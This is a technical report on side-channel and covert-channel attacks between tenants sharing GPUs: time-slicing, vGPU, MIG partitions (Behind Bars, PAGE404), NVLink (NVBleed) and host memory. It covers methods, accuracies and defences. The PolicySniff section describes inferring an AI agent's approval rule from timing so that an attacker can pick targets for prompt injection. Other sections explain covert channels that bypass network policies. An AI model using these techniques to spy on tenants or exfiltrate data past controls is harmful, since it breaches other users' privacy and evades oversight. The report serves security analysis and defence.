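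CUDA programs under MPS run together instead of taking turns, and when the researchers timed a CUDA workload under MPS, the signal disappeared. Graphics programs cannot run under MPS, so Chrome still took turns with the attacker, and the attack was 93.6% accurate. Most pods in a machine-learning cluster run CUDA programs, so MPS should protect them from this particular attack, although a crash in one program can also crash the others sharing MPS.

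Other tenants on the same GPU make the attack harder. Kim and colleagues tested it with one to three background programs running. The score averaged 85.9% when the attacker had made the reference recordings with the same number of programs running. When the number differed, it averaged 67.7% and fell as low as 50.2%. A busy inference cluster, where the load changes with every request, would probably be noisier still. The attacker can adapt to some extent, because NVIDIA's standard command-line tool often shows how busy the GPU is.

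All these tests ran on consumer graphics cards in a desktop-class machine without Kubernetes. They show that the leak exists and is strong under favorable conditions, but not how well the attack works between pods in a real cluster.

### The proposed defences and NVIDIA's reply

An operator could block ordinary programs from using CUDA's timing functions or make the functions less precise, but the attacker might find another clock, and many legitimate programs use these functions to measure performance. NVIDIA could also vary the maximum length of a turn, which would disrupt an attack tuned to one value. NVIDIA's software for cars already lets developers change this limit.

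Kim and colleagues also suggest giving every pod the same number of replicas in Kubernetes, assuming that each replica corresponds to a turn of fixed length. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't support that assumption. The replica count only limits how many pods the scheduler may place on a GPU, and it doesn't affect how the GPU divides its time among processes. Turns of equal length would stop the leak, but the GPU would sit idle whenever a program finished early, and the reason for sharing a GPU is to avoid idle time.

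There is no patch, and the most convincing defence is to keep untrusted tenants off the same GPU or put them in separate MIG partitions. NVIDIA recommended the same when the researchers reported the attack, and pointed users with sensitive work to MIG and confidential computing. It acknowledged the findings but said such leaks are hard to remove without a large loss of performance.

### PolicySniff: reading an AI agent's instructions from its timing

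*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same empty loop to spy on a language model running on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The target was an AI agent whose operator had either required it to ask for approval before consequential actions, such as deleting files, or allowed it to act straight away. Knowing which agents act without asking would help an attacker who plans to plant hostile instructions in a document.

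The attack works because of the model's mixture-of-experts structure, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The choice of experts depends on the preceding text, including the operator's rule. In the software that Fu and colleagues tested, each chosen expert runs as a separate piece of work on the GPU, so a different rule leads to a slightly different running time. The two rules had the same number of tokens, and the model had already processed them before the measurement began, so the attacker was not detecting a longer prompt.

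In the main test, the attacker identified the rule with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules, so the attacker learned more from timing alone than someone who could see the agent's decisions would have.

The attack relied on conditions that favored the attacker, though. The attacker knew both possible rules, the exact task and the order of the requests, and could run the same model on the same GPU beforehand. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third tenant was active. The attack also noticeably slowed the victim in tests that compared different pauses between measurements.

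| Attacker's pause between measurements | Accuracy | Victim's median time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack not running | – | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 93.8% | 7.5 seconds |
| None | 95.8% | 11.8 seconds |

A tenant whose requests suddenly take three times as long has reason to investigate, although another tenant's legitimate workload can cause the same delay on a time-sliced GPU.

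Fu and colleagues ran the main test with the agent and the attacker inside a single MIG partition. According to NVIDIA's documentation, operators can combine time-slicing with MIG, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, the time-slicing setting has no effect on a MIG partition. The test indicates that programs in one partition still take turns and that the attacker can measure those turns, although the setting may well not affect their length. In a related test, an observer in a neighbouring partition of the same GPU saw no sign of the agent's activity.

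Operators can also keep the rule out of the model by having a separate program apply it after the model answers. When the researchers tested this, the attacker did no better than guessing. It worked because the program had reliable information about each action and whether the user had authorised it, which is harder to get for an agent with many tools. Serving software that processes the chosen experts together may also leak less. Fu and colleagues found a constant pattern of CUDA kernels in vLLM during decode, but their attack measures prefill, so this does not prove that vLLM is safe.

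### Crossing between virtual machines

vGPU gives each tenant a fixed share of GPU memory, which solves the memory problem in the four-pod example. But unless the operator combines vGPU with MIG, the virtual machines still take turns on the same compute units, and some of the GPU's internal state survives from one turn to the next.

*Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) describes an attack that uses that leftover state to spy on another virtual machine. Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU must translate into physical ones. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) is a small cache of recent translations that saves the GPU from repeating the lookup. On the NVIDIA A10, a common choice for vGPU services, the whole chip shares the last level of the TLB, which has 256 sets of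 eight entries each.

The attack is a form of Prime+Probe that targets the TLB instead of a data cache. The attacker's program fills all 256 TLB sets with its own translations during one turn. After the victim's turn, the program times accesses to each set to find where the victim's translations have displaced its own.

Recording only whether the victim touched each TLB set reveals little, because a graphics program can touch nearly all of them in a single turn. Jin and colleagues therefore counted how many of the eight entries in a set the victim had displaced. The TLB discards the least recently used entry, so if the attacker checks the entries in their original order, reloading the first missing one pushes out the next, and one lost entry looks like eight. Checking them in reverse order avoids this, so the total checking time rises with the number of entries lost. A complete round takes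 about a tenth of a millisecond, well within a turn of at least one millisecond.

The first case study was the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, played on a rented virtual machine. The attacker plays against the victim and rents another virtual machine on the same GPU. A player who stands still causes less GPU work than one who moves, so the attacker can tell when the victim is lying in wait. To find out where, the attacker walks up to a likely hiding place, staying behind the obstacle. The victim's game does not draw a player who is out of sight, but apparently still does a little work to check whether the player is visible. The researchers tried six hiding places on each of four maps. The signal passed the detection threshold at the right place every time and never at a wrong one. This was a small test, however, with only one true hiding place per map.

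In the second case study, the attacker identified which of 100 websites the victim had opened on a virtual desktop, with an average accuracy of 91%. The attacker was right in all 20 attempts for 44 of the sites, but accuracy was only 45% for the worst two.

The researchers ran both case studies on their own server, but they found signs that the cloud providers Microsoft Azure and Vultr use the same default scheduling. The researchers did not attack a language model. CUDA workloads also use the TLB, so an attack on them is plausible, but its accuracy is unknown.

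NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug and said newer GPU designs would isolate the TLB better. On existing GPUs, NVIDIA could clear the TLB after every turn, but Jin and colleagues think the slowdown from each program rebuilding its translations may be too great in practice. A tenant can add random memory accesses to hide the real pattern, or watch for unusually frequent TLB misses as a sign of attack. Giving each virtual machine its own kernel doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker never has to break into a kernel.

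### LeftoverLocals: data that stayed behind

Unlike the timing attacks, which infer a victim's activity, a flaw called LeftoverLocals let an attacker read some of the victim's data directly. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024. GPU programs use a small, fast memory inside each compute unit, called local memory, as scratch space. On the affected GPUs, nothing cleared it between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there.

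In a test on a language model with seven billion parameters, running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker's program recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran it, or about 181 MB over one answer. This data included the input to the model's last layer. The model was public, so the attacker could repeat that layer's calculation and reconstruct most of the answer's text.

Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had the flaw. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA GPUs, so it would not have affected the clusters described so far. Apple fixed it in its A17 and M3 chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some of their products. AMD announced a mode that clears leftover data and stops programs from running side by side. An administrator has to switch it on, so anyone who shares AMD GPUs between tenants should check whether their machines use it.

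### Who can share a time-sliced GPU

Time-slicing is a sensible choice for pods that belong to one team, or to teams in one company that don't mind each other knowing which models they run. Their main risk is an accident, which the operator can reduce by limiting memory in each server's settings and placing fewer pods on each GPU. Training jobs and services that guarantee fast responses are a poor fit even when the teams trust each other, because any other pod on the GPU can slow them down.

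Customers who do not know each other should not share a GPU this way, because a malicious one can fill the GPU's memory and stop every other server on it, or attack the driver that all the containers share. The same applies to code that an AI agent has written and nobody has read. The attacks that measure a neighbour's turns or probe the vGPU's TLB may be too fragile to worry most customers, and the researchers did not use them to recover prompts or weights.

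A vGPU largely removes both dangers and is a reasonable choice for ordinary business customers. A tenant who has to hide even what kind of model or agent they are running needs a dedicated GPU or, as a cheaper compromise, a dedicated MIG partition.

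## Tenants on hardware partitions of one GPU: the Behind Bars and PAGE404 attacks

A tenant with its own MIG partition does not take turns on the GPU, so a neighbour cannot time its turns. Researchers have found several components that partitions still share, although NVIDIA promises cloud providers that under MIG "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". On its 2026 product page, NVIDIA also calls the partitions on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs "fully isolated". The leaks through these shared components are much less serious than a container escape, but a tenant can use them to find out which language model a neighbour is running and roughly how long its answers are.

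### What MIG divides, and which attacks that stops

MIG gives each partition a separate path all the way from its compute units to GPU memory. A read goes through the partition's ports on the chip's internal network to its L2 cache slices and, if the data is not there, then through its memory channels.

Two MIG partitions have no L2 cache sets (small groups of storage slots) in common. This stops Prime+Probe and similar attacks, which work only if the victim's data evicts the attacker's from the same set.

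Gu and colleagues confirmed this on an H100. Their test program filled every L2 set in its own partition, waited while a program in another partition read, wrote or updated memory, and then checked whether any of its own data had been evicted. They repeated this 1,000 times for each activity and saw no evictions. The one exception was that when a program ended, destroying its context emptied the L2 cache of every partition on the GPU. An attacker can learn little from this, because a program normally destroys its context only when it shuts down.

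### Earlier leaks through the translation cache and the PCIe bus

The first published attack on MIG used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the GPU's cache of recent address translations. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that the A30 and A100 have three levels of TLB. The upper two belong to particular groups of compute units, so MIG separates them along with those units. The last level serves the whole chip, and MIG did not divide it.

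Zhang and colleagues used the last-level TLB as a covert channel. It has two halves, each with a small buffer for translations that no longer fit. The sender pushes the receiver's translations out of one buffer to send a 0 and out of the other to send a 1. The receiver constantly reads memory through both halves and times each read. A read takes under 850 clock cycles if the translation is still there and over 1,250 if it is gone.

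They tested the channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial GPU service based on Kubernetes, where they registered several accounts and got three of their own tenants onto one A100. The channel carried about 31 kbit/s with 0.23% of bits wrong, or about 17 kbit/s with no errors. The speed hardly changed when a third tenant trained an image-recognition model on the same GPU, but it fell to about 25 kbit/s when the sender's own partition was busy with training.

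The channel had so little interference because ordinary programs rarely need the last-level TLB. The second level alone can hold translations for 64 GB of memory, more than any partition has. For the same reason, a spy can normally learn little about an unsuspecting victim's work from the last level. But programs do use it when they start, because the upper levels are still empty. In a preliminary test, the researchers could always tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a victim was starting.

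Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. According to NVIDIA documentation cited by Gu and colleagues, the Hopper generation closes this leak. Jin and colleagues later attacked a TLB on a GPU that virtual machines share by taking turns.

In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues examined the PCIe bus, which NVIDIA does not promise to divide between partitions. They split an A100 into seven partitions and timed copies from main memory to one of them. The copy time grew roughly in proportion to the number of partitions copying at once. Their covert channel based on this delay carried 6.8 kbit/s with an error rate of 3.3%.

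The PCIe bus can also reveal a victim's model if the model is too large for its partition. Some model servers then keep part of the weights in main memory and copy them to the GPU as each layer needs them. The size and timing of these copies depend on the model. Miao and colleagues read the GPU's PCIe traffic every 20 milliseconds through NVIDIA's monitoring library, which needs no administrator rights, and correctly identified which of 12 models was running in 93.75% of cases. An operator could block access to these readings, but an attacker could time their own copies instead. Giving each partition a fixed share of the PCIe bandwidth would stop the leak, but bandwidth would sit idle whenever a partition didn't use its full share. A model that fits in its partition causes very little PCIe traffic while it answers requests, so this attack would probably fail against it.

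### How launching a CUDA kernel slows a neighbour's reads

Behind Bars, which Gu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, works even if the whole model fits in its partition. It also crosses the boundary between partitions in the L2 cache, which NVIDIA's documentation specifically says is divided.

The attack uses memory barriers. To save time, a GPU may complete memory operations in a different order from the program's, which can cause errors when threads (the parallel strands of a GPU program) work together. Suppose one thread writes a result and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready. If the flag reaches memory first, another thread may read an old value instead of the result. A memory barrier between the two writes prevents this by making the thread wait until all its earlier memory operations are complete.

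Gu and colleagues found the leak with NVIDIA's own profiler, a tool that counts events inside the GPU. In one partition, they profiled a simple counting loop, which should hardly have used the L2 cache. With nothing else running, the profiler recorded about 2,000 L2 requests. When a program in another partition repeatedly launched CUDA kernels, the number rose to about 43,000. Almost all the extra requests were memory barriers, although the loop contained none.

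To check the cause, Gu and colleagues replaced the other program with one that only issued barriers. The profiler then recorded up to 194,000 barriers in the partition with the counting loop, compared with under 1,000 before. Barriers that apply to the whole GPU or the whole computer had this effect, but those that apply only within a small group of threads did not. NVIDIA does not document the mechanism, but they think such a barrier triggers an operation in the L2 slices of every partition.

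Few machine-learning programs issue many barriers themselves, but the measurements suggest that the driver issues them whenever a program launches a CUDA kernel, creates or destroys a context, or frees, copies or clears GPU memory. Kernel launches are by far the most common of these operations in a language model. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, included about 19,000 launches and fewer than 1,000 of the other operations combined. The number of barriers doesn't depend on how much work each kernel does, so the attacker can see how often the victim launches kernels but not what they calculate.

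Ordinary tenants usually cannot access the profiler, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect on timing. When thousands of threads read from the L2 cache at once, kernel launches in another partition slowed the reads by about 0.6% on average. But single measurements varied too much to be useful, because many of those taken during a launch were no longer than normal ones.

An undocumented load instruction in NVIDIA's compiled libraries is a better instrument for detecting launches in another partition. It seems to follow stricter ordering rules. Launches there slow the instruction by about 0.7%, or around 11 clock cycles in a read of nearly 1,600, but its timing is so steady that the slowed readings form a clearly separate group. The attacker can therefore record the victim's launches with a program that needs no special rights and never touches the victim's data.

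### Measuring the covert channel

Gu and colleagues first tested the method as a covert channel on a server with one 80 GB H100. The sender launches CUDA kernels repeatedly to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, while the receiver times its reads in another partition. Shortening the time for each bit increases both the bit rate and the share of bits received incorrectly.

Channel capacity combines speed and errors in one number. It is the highest rate at which a sender could transmit data reliably with the best possible error correction:

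capacity = R × (1 − H(e)).

Here R is the raw number of bits per second and e is the fraction that arrive wrong. H is the binary entropy function, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about each bit:

H(e) = −e × log₂(e) − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e).

With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals the raw rate. If half the bits are wrong, H is 1 and the capacity is 0, because the receiver could do as well by guessing. The barrier channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kbit/s.

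### Identifying the model and counting its tokens

In the side-channel tests, the victim runs a language model. Each layer launches a series of CUDA kernels that take different amounts of time, so the gaps between launches form a pattern that differs between models.

Gu and colleagues collected 20 models from Hugging Face, including small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They recorded each model 300 times with varying prompts, measuring the delay every 0.2 milliseconds for three seconds. They then trained a small neural network to identify the model from a recording. Its F1 score on recordings not used in training averaged 94.28%, compared with about 5% for guessing.

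The recordings also show when the model moves from prefill to decode. Prefill slows the attacker's reads less than decode does, because it uses longer CUDA kernels and launches them less often.

The attacker can infer the number of tokens in an answer from how long the decode phase lasts. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, answers of 30 to 32 tokens took roughly 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to decode, or about 0.06 seconds per token, so one extra token makes a visible difference. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker found the exact number 97.4% of the time.

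Prompt length is harder to measure because the model processes the prompt's tokens together, so a longer prompt adds relatively little time. On the same model, the attacker could distinguish prompt lengths only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy. Gu and colleagues consider prompt length very difficult to infer for Llama-3.2 1B because the model finishes prefill so quickly.

They also tried the attack on other workloads:

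| Victim's workload | What the attacker tried to identify | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Search through a social network's connections | Which of 5 known networks | 98.4% |
| Object detection in traffic-camera images | Light or heavy traffic | 83% |
| Language model with a mixture-of-experts structure | Which of 20 known prompts | 99% |

The 20 prompts in the last test all had the same number of tokens, so the attacker could not tell them apart by length. The pattern of kernel launches differed because each prompt used the model's experts differently. An attacker who already suspects that a victim is using one of a few prompts might be able to confirm which one. The researchers did not try to reconstruct an unknown prompt, which is much harder.

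### The conditions Behind Bars needs

The attacker needs recordings of every candidate model in advance. These are easy to get for public models but not for one that a company trained and never released. A private model with the same structure as a public one might still produce a similar pattern, because the launches depend more on structure than on weights.

The victim also has to process a fixed number of requests at a time, and the length measurements assume that this number is one. If a server handles eight requests together, the attacker may see eight answers end at different times but cannot tell which answer belongs to which prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG users often process one request at a time, because a busy service would rent more than a partition. This is plausible for a personal assistant or an internal tool, but servers such as vLLM combine requests whenever several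 arrive together, so even a small service would not always meet the condition.

Other tenants on the GPU add noise because the attacker can't distinguish their kernel launches from the victim's. With one extra tenant launching 1,000 kernels a second, the capacity of the covert channel fell from 1.57 to 1.30 kbit/s. With two, each launching 3,000 a second, it fell to 0.77 kbit/s. The researchers did not measure how this noise affects attempts to identify models. It probably interferes more with those, because the victim, unlike the sender in a covert channel, doesn't adjust its work to make the signal clearer.

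The result also depends on the GPU model. The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A30 and A100, barriers still cross between partitions, but launching a CUDA kernel does not trigger them, so two programs can still use the covert channel but the attacks on language models fail. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference in any test.

### Defences and disclosure

A tenant can hide its kernel launches by renting a second partition and running a program there that issues barriers at random, but this costs money and leaves less of the GPU for useful work. Adding random barriers to the main program is cheaper, but it slows that program's memory operations much more than a neighbour's.

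Another option is to merge many short CUDA kernels into a few long ones, so that the attacker sees fewer launches. Programmers already do this for speed, but it takes a lot of work, and NVIDIA's closed libraries contain many short kernels that outsiders can't merge. Many model servers record a series of CUDA kernels and submit it as one unit, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether this reduces the number of barriers.

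The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report on 25 July, asked for a three-month embargo, and lifted it on 13 October. It gave no details of a fix for Hopper but said that Blackwell isolates partitions better and makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. The researchers have not published tests on Blackwell, so it is unclear how much of the attack still works there.

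The researchers also informed AMD, whose MI300X can be partitioned in a similar way, although they had no AMD hardware to test. AMD investigated and told them it planned to advise customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

### PAGE404: spying on the movement of memory pages

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read main memory directly through a fast link, which helps when a model's data does not fit in GPU memory. Main memory is slower than GPU memory, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. After 256 reads of a region, the hardware notifies the GPU driver, which moves the data to GPU memory in 64 KB blocks called pages.

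In *PAGE404*, published in October 2026, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh found that both the counters and the driver's handling of these moves leak information between MIG partitions.

The GH200 has only 256 access counters, in eight sets of 32, and all partitions share them. When a set is full and the GPU reads a new region of main memory, that region takes over a counter that was tracking another region. An attacker can detect this by reading a page almost 256 times, waiting, and then making the last few reads needed for the driver to move the page. If the page doesn't move, another program has taken the counter and the count has restarted from zero. This is similar to Prime+Probe, except that the programs compete for counters instead of space in a data cache.

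For a covert channel, the sender takes over the receiver's counter to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. The two programs have to use the same set, which depends on physical addresses that they cannot see. Nazaraliyev and colleagues solved this by requesting memory in blocks of 512 MB, because each such block covers all 256 counters. The channel carried 8,500 bit/s with an error rate of 1.5%. For that error rate, the binary entropy is

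H(0.015) ≈ 0.091 + 0.021 = 0.112,

so the capacity is about 8,500 × (1 − 0.112), or roughly 7,500 bit/s. Using two sets in parallel almost doubled the raw rate but raised the error rate to about 5%.

The other leak comes from the driver. After the hardware reports that a page has reached 256 reads, the driver reads the notification, determines where the page should go and starts the copy. A single driver serves all the partitions and does these steps one after another, so the attacker's page moves later if the driver is busy with another tenant's request. The attacker measures the delay by counting how many more times it can read the page in main memory before the page moves. On an otherwise idle machine, the count is usually 20 to 30.

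The driver delay carried about 8,100 bit/s with a 4% error rate when used as a covert channel, but it worked in only about half of the runs because the sender could not fully control how busy the driver was. The table compares it with the other channels between MIG partitions, using the same capacity formula for each.

| Shared component | GPU | Raw rate | Error rate | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
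| Last-level TLB | A100 | 31,360 bit/s | 0.23% | About 30,600 bit/s |
| PCIe bus | A100 | 6,800 bit/s | 3.3% | About 5,400 bit/s |
| Memory barriers | H100 | – | – | 1,570 bit/s |
| Access counters, one set | GH200 | 8,500 bit/s | 1.5% | About 7,500 bit/s |
| Access counters, two sets | GH200 | 15,500 bit/s | About 5% | About 11,000 bit/s |
| Driver delay | GH200 | 8,100 bit/s | 4% | About 6,100 bit/s |

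These capacities are approximate. The formula assumes that every error flips a bit, but the error rates for the TLB and GH200 channels also include bits that the receiver missed or counted twice.

### What PAGE404 could identify

The driver delay was more useful than the counters for spying on a victim. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used it to identify the 20 language models from the Behind Bars tests, with an F1 score of up to 93.7%. They also used it to tell 25 sample CUDA programs apart, with a score of 93.6%.

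The researchers then tested whether an attacker could train on one company's machine and attack another's. They made the reference recordings on CloudLab, a research platform, and identified models on a GH200 rented from the cloud company Lambda. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. The method relies on the burst of activity when a model loads, so the attacker must already be watching when the victim starts the server, which happens rarely if the server runs for weeks at a time.

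The attacker could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, including both the prompt and the answer. In a test with 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average. The prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens, so most of the variation in the count came from the answers.

This test was easier than a real attack in two ways. First, the model was slow, taking about 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens was about 1.5 seconds. On a faster server, the same timing error would cover many more tokens. Second, the attacker recognised the end of an answer by what the researchers call a tear-down pattern, which seems to come from the program exiting and releasing its GPU resources. A model server that stays loaded between requests might not produce as clear a signal.

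The access counters leaked less about ordinary programs. They revealed which of ten small CUDA programs the victim was running, with a score of 94.5%, but only after the researchers had changed those programs to keep their data in main memory. A program that puts all its data in GPU memory from the start doesn't use the counters.

The driver delay revealed even the work of a victim that did not use the GPU. The attacker distinguished 25 standard processor benchmarks with a score of up to 89%. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this leak to a lock that Linux uses when it changes a program's memory layout, because the driver needs the same lock to move a page. But Linux keeps a separate lock for each process, so it is unclear why a victim's memory changes would delay an attacker's page. Competition for another part of the operating system may cause the delay. The measurements show a leak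 either way, but a defence that focused on this lock might not stop it.

### NVIDIA's reply to PAGE404

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between the GH200's processor and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't require a shared physical NVLink connection. They argue that tenants on a machine with several GH200 modules can still delay each other through the driver and the operating system's memory management.

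The researchers have the better argument about NVLink, because the driver delay arises in software that all tenants share. NVIDIA has a stronger case that the leak is coarse. The conference's reviewers also wrote that recovering a language model's input or output would have made the paper stronger. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest that a future attack could estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim reads a particular region of memory, but even that would not directly reveal the data.

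To close the leak completely, NVIDIA would have to give each partition its own access counters and keep one tenant's requests from delaying another's in the driver. Separate drivers in virtual machines might help with the delays, but NVIDIA's vGPU software does not support machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200, so tenants there have to use MIG from containers that share a host driver. Even with vGPU, the delay might move to the vGPU manager on the host. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another 2026 attack, MIGraine, which uses page faults to cross between MIG partitions that belong to separate vGPUs.

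### What the leaks are worth to an attacker

These side channels reveal which known model is running, when it is busy and, under favourable conditions, how long its prompts and answers are. They do not reveal a model's weights or the text of an unknown prompt.

Many companies advertise which model they use. Identifying the model is more useful to an attacker when the company hides it, because the attacker can then look for prompts known to make that model misbehave. Some services also choose a model based on the user's request, for example by sending programming questions to one model and simple questions to another, so identifying the model reveals something about the request.

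Prompt and answer lengths alone are weak evidence, since a request for a summary and a question about a long document can look the same. They are more informative if the attacker already knows what the service does. For example, if a medical service gives answers of a fixed length for each diagnosis, an exact token count could identify the diagnosis.

The attacker also has to get a partition on the victim's GPU. On a public cloud, the provider's scheduler decides where each pod runs, so an attacker may have to rent many partitions and still not know which customers share the same GPUs. This makes it hard to target a particular company but does little to protect against someone who is willing to spy on any customer. Inside one organisation, the cluster may have only a few GPUs, so an attacker can much more easily get a partition on the same GPU as a chosen team.

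MIG is therefore still much better than time-slicing for tenants who do not trust each other. In a cluster of ordinary containers, a flaw in the shared GPU driver is a greater danger than any of these leaks. A tenant who needs to hide even which model it runs should rent a whole GPU. On a GH200, that tenant should rent the whole machine, because the driver delay also reveals work on the CPU.

The covert channels matter when malicious code is already running inside the victim's pod, for example from a poisoned machine-learning library. A strict NetworkPolicy can stop that code from sending data over the network, but not from signalling to another partition through the GPU. At 1,570 bit/s, a 50-character password would take about a quarter of a second to send, and a 100 MB model about six days. The TLB channel on an A100 could send the same model in about seven hours. If a cluster relies on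 network rules to keep secrets inside a pod, that pod should not share a GPU with an untrusted tenant, even in a separate partition.

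## Tenants on separate GPUs in one machine: the NVBleed attack

A tenant with a whole GPU does not share that GPU's caches, memory or computing time with other tenants. But a typical GPU server holds eight GPUs, and the provider may rent them to different tenants. Those tenants still share the server's main memory and the NVLink connections between the GPUs, and researchers have found leaks through both.

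### How one tenant can observe another's NVLink traffic

A large model often needs several GPUs. The model server splits the work of each layer between them, and the GPUs exchange partial results before they start the next layer. NVLink provides fast connections for these exchanges, with up to 300 GB/s for each V100, a GPU from 2017, and up to 1,800 GB/s for each B200. On many older servers, each link runs directly between two GPUs instead of through switch chips.

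Two programs that send data over the same link share its capacity, and each can measure the resulting delay. On a 25 GB/s link, a 100 KB copy takes about 4 microseconds if the link is idle (ignoring startup time) and about 8 if another program is using half the capacity. A program that repeatedly times small copies can therefore record when the other program transfers data and roughly how much.

In *NVBleed*, Dutta, Marquez and colleagues (2025) turned this delay into an attack and also found a second leak. The GPU counts the data that crosses its links, and ordinary programs could read the counters. An attacker who uses them doesn't have to send traffic or infer anything from delays.

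The covert channel based on delays carried over 70 kbit/s, with 4.78% of the bits wrong. *Beyond the Bridge* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reported 33 kbit/s. The binary entropy for an error rate of 4.78% is about 0.28, so the newer channel's capacity is about 70 × (1 − 0.28), or roughly 50 kbit/s. That is faster than any of the channels between MIG partitions, and could move a 100 MB model out of a pod in about four and a half hours.

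An attacker can also tell from the traffic what a victim is running. A training job, for example, exchanges results in a burst at the end of each step, and the size and spacing of the bursts depend on the model. Dutta and colleagues recorded the traffic from 18 scientific and deep-learning applications and trained a classifier to recognise them. It reached an F1 score of up to 97.78%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In another test, the attacker identified which 3D character a victim was drawing in Blender, a graphics program that can use several GPUs, with a score of up to 91.56%.

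The Blender attack also worked between virtual machines on Google Cloud, with scores above 88%. The researchers rented one Google instance with four V100s, created both virtual machines inside it, and used the counters instead of the delays. The test shows that a separate virtual machine does not necessarily hide the counters, but it does not show that one Google customer could have spied on another.

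### What the attacker needs, and what has changed since

NVBleed works only if the victim uses more than one GPU, because a model server on a single GPU sends nothing over NVLink. The attacker needs a GPU in the same machine and recordings of the programs they want to recognise, but does not need administrator rights.

The timing attack also requires the attacker to send traffic over a link that the victim uses. This is difficult in Kubernetes, where a container normally sees only the GPUs assigned to it. On a server with direct links between GPUs, a tenant with exclusive GPUs ordinarily cannot use the link between two of the victim's GPUs. The counters are therefore a greater risk to such tenants than the timing attack.

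Dutta and colleagues tested only the first two generations of NVLink, which are now several generations old. Nazaraliyev and colleagues, all of whom also worked on NVBleed, wrote in the PAGE404 paper that attacks of this kind depend on saturating the link, which is increasingly hard as links get faster. A faster link doesn't hide the counters, though, so anyone who rents out newer machines should check which counters a tenant can read.

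The researchers propose restricting access to the counters and making the GPU's clock less precise. Restricting the counters has little downside, because the operator's monitoring software can run with administrator rights. A less precise clock is a weaker defence, because an attacker can often recover the lost precision by averaging many measurements.

Neither Google nor NVIDIA appears to have published a fix for NVBleed. The closest thing to a public position is NVIDIA's reply to PAGE404 that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Keeping such tenants apart is sound advice for operators, but nothing in an ordinary Kubernetes cluster enforces it. The scheduler counts free GPUs and will place two unrelated tenants on one board if their requests fit. An operator can partition the NVLink switches, as Ubicloud does, but NVBleed's tests do not show whether partitioned switches still leak.

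### A leak through main memory

In November, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described a leak between GPUs that have no NVLink. The main test machine was a workstation with two GPUs, each with its own PCIe connection and IOMMU. The GPUs still shared a memory controller, the part of the processor that handles reads from and writes to the memory chips.

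The IOMMU translates every address a GPU uses in main memory. It keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up missing ones in tables in main memory. A GPU that writes to many different pages therefore causes table lookups that the memory controller must handle in addition to the GPU's own data.

To detect this, the attacker reserves a buffer in main memory and runs a program on their own GPU that reads from it continuously. Each read depends on the result of the one before, so the GPU cannot overlap them. The program times the reads in blocks. A read normally takes somewhat under a microsecond, but it takes longer when the controller is busy with the victim's traffic.

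| What the victim's GPU does | Machine | Change in the attacker's read time |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 4 GB/s across a large area of main memory | Workstation | About 80 ns slower |
| Writes 4 GB/s within a small area | Workstation | No slowdown |
| Writes across a large area, IOMMU switched off | Workstation | No slowdown |
| Reads from a large area | Workstation | Under 1 ns |
| Writes through the same memory controller | Two-socket server | 336 ns slower |
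| Writes through a different memory controller | Two-socket server | 0.3 ns slower |

The delay depends on the victim's footprint, the number of different main-memory pages it touches. On the workstation, the delay grew with the footprint up to about 24 MB and then levelled off. An attacker can therefore distinguish a small footprint from a large one but not measure it precisely. In a test with five possible footprints, a classifier picked the right one 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

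The IOMMU seems to cause the leak, but switching it off would be a poor fix because it would leave the host's memory unprotected from tenants' GPUs. Song and colleagues could not repeat the IOMMU test on the other two machines, which they did not administer, so the cause is less certain there.

### What the memory leak reveals about a language model

The victims in these tests were language models that kept part of their weights in main memory to save space on the GPU. They also write intermediate results back to main memory while generating text. The attacker's reads stay slow until the model finishes its answer, so how long the slowdown lasts indicates the length of the answer.

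On the two-socket server, the attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation with the true lengths of 0.99 (1 is a perfect match) when the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, and of 0.71 to 0.80 when the model decided where to stop. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker's program could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. In tests on three larger models, the attack succeeded in six of nine runs.

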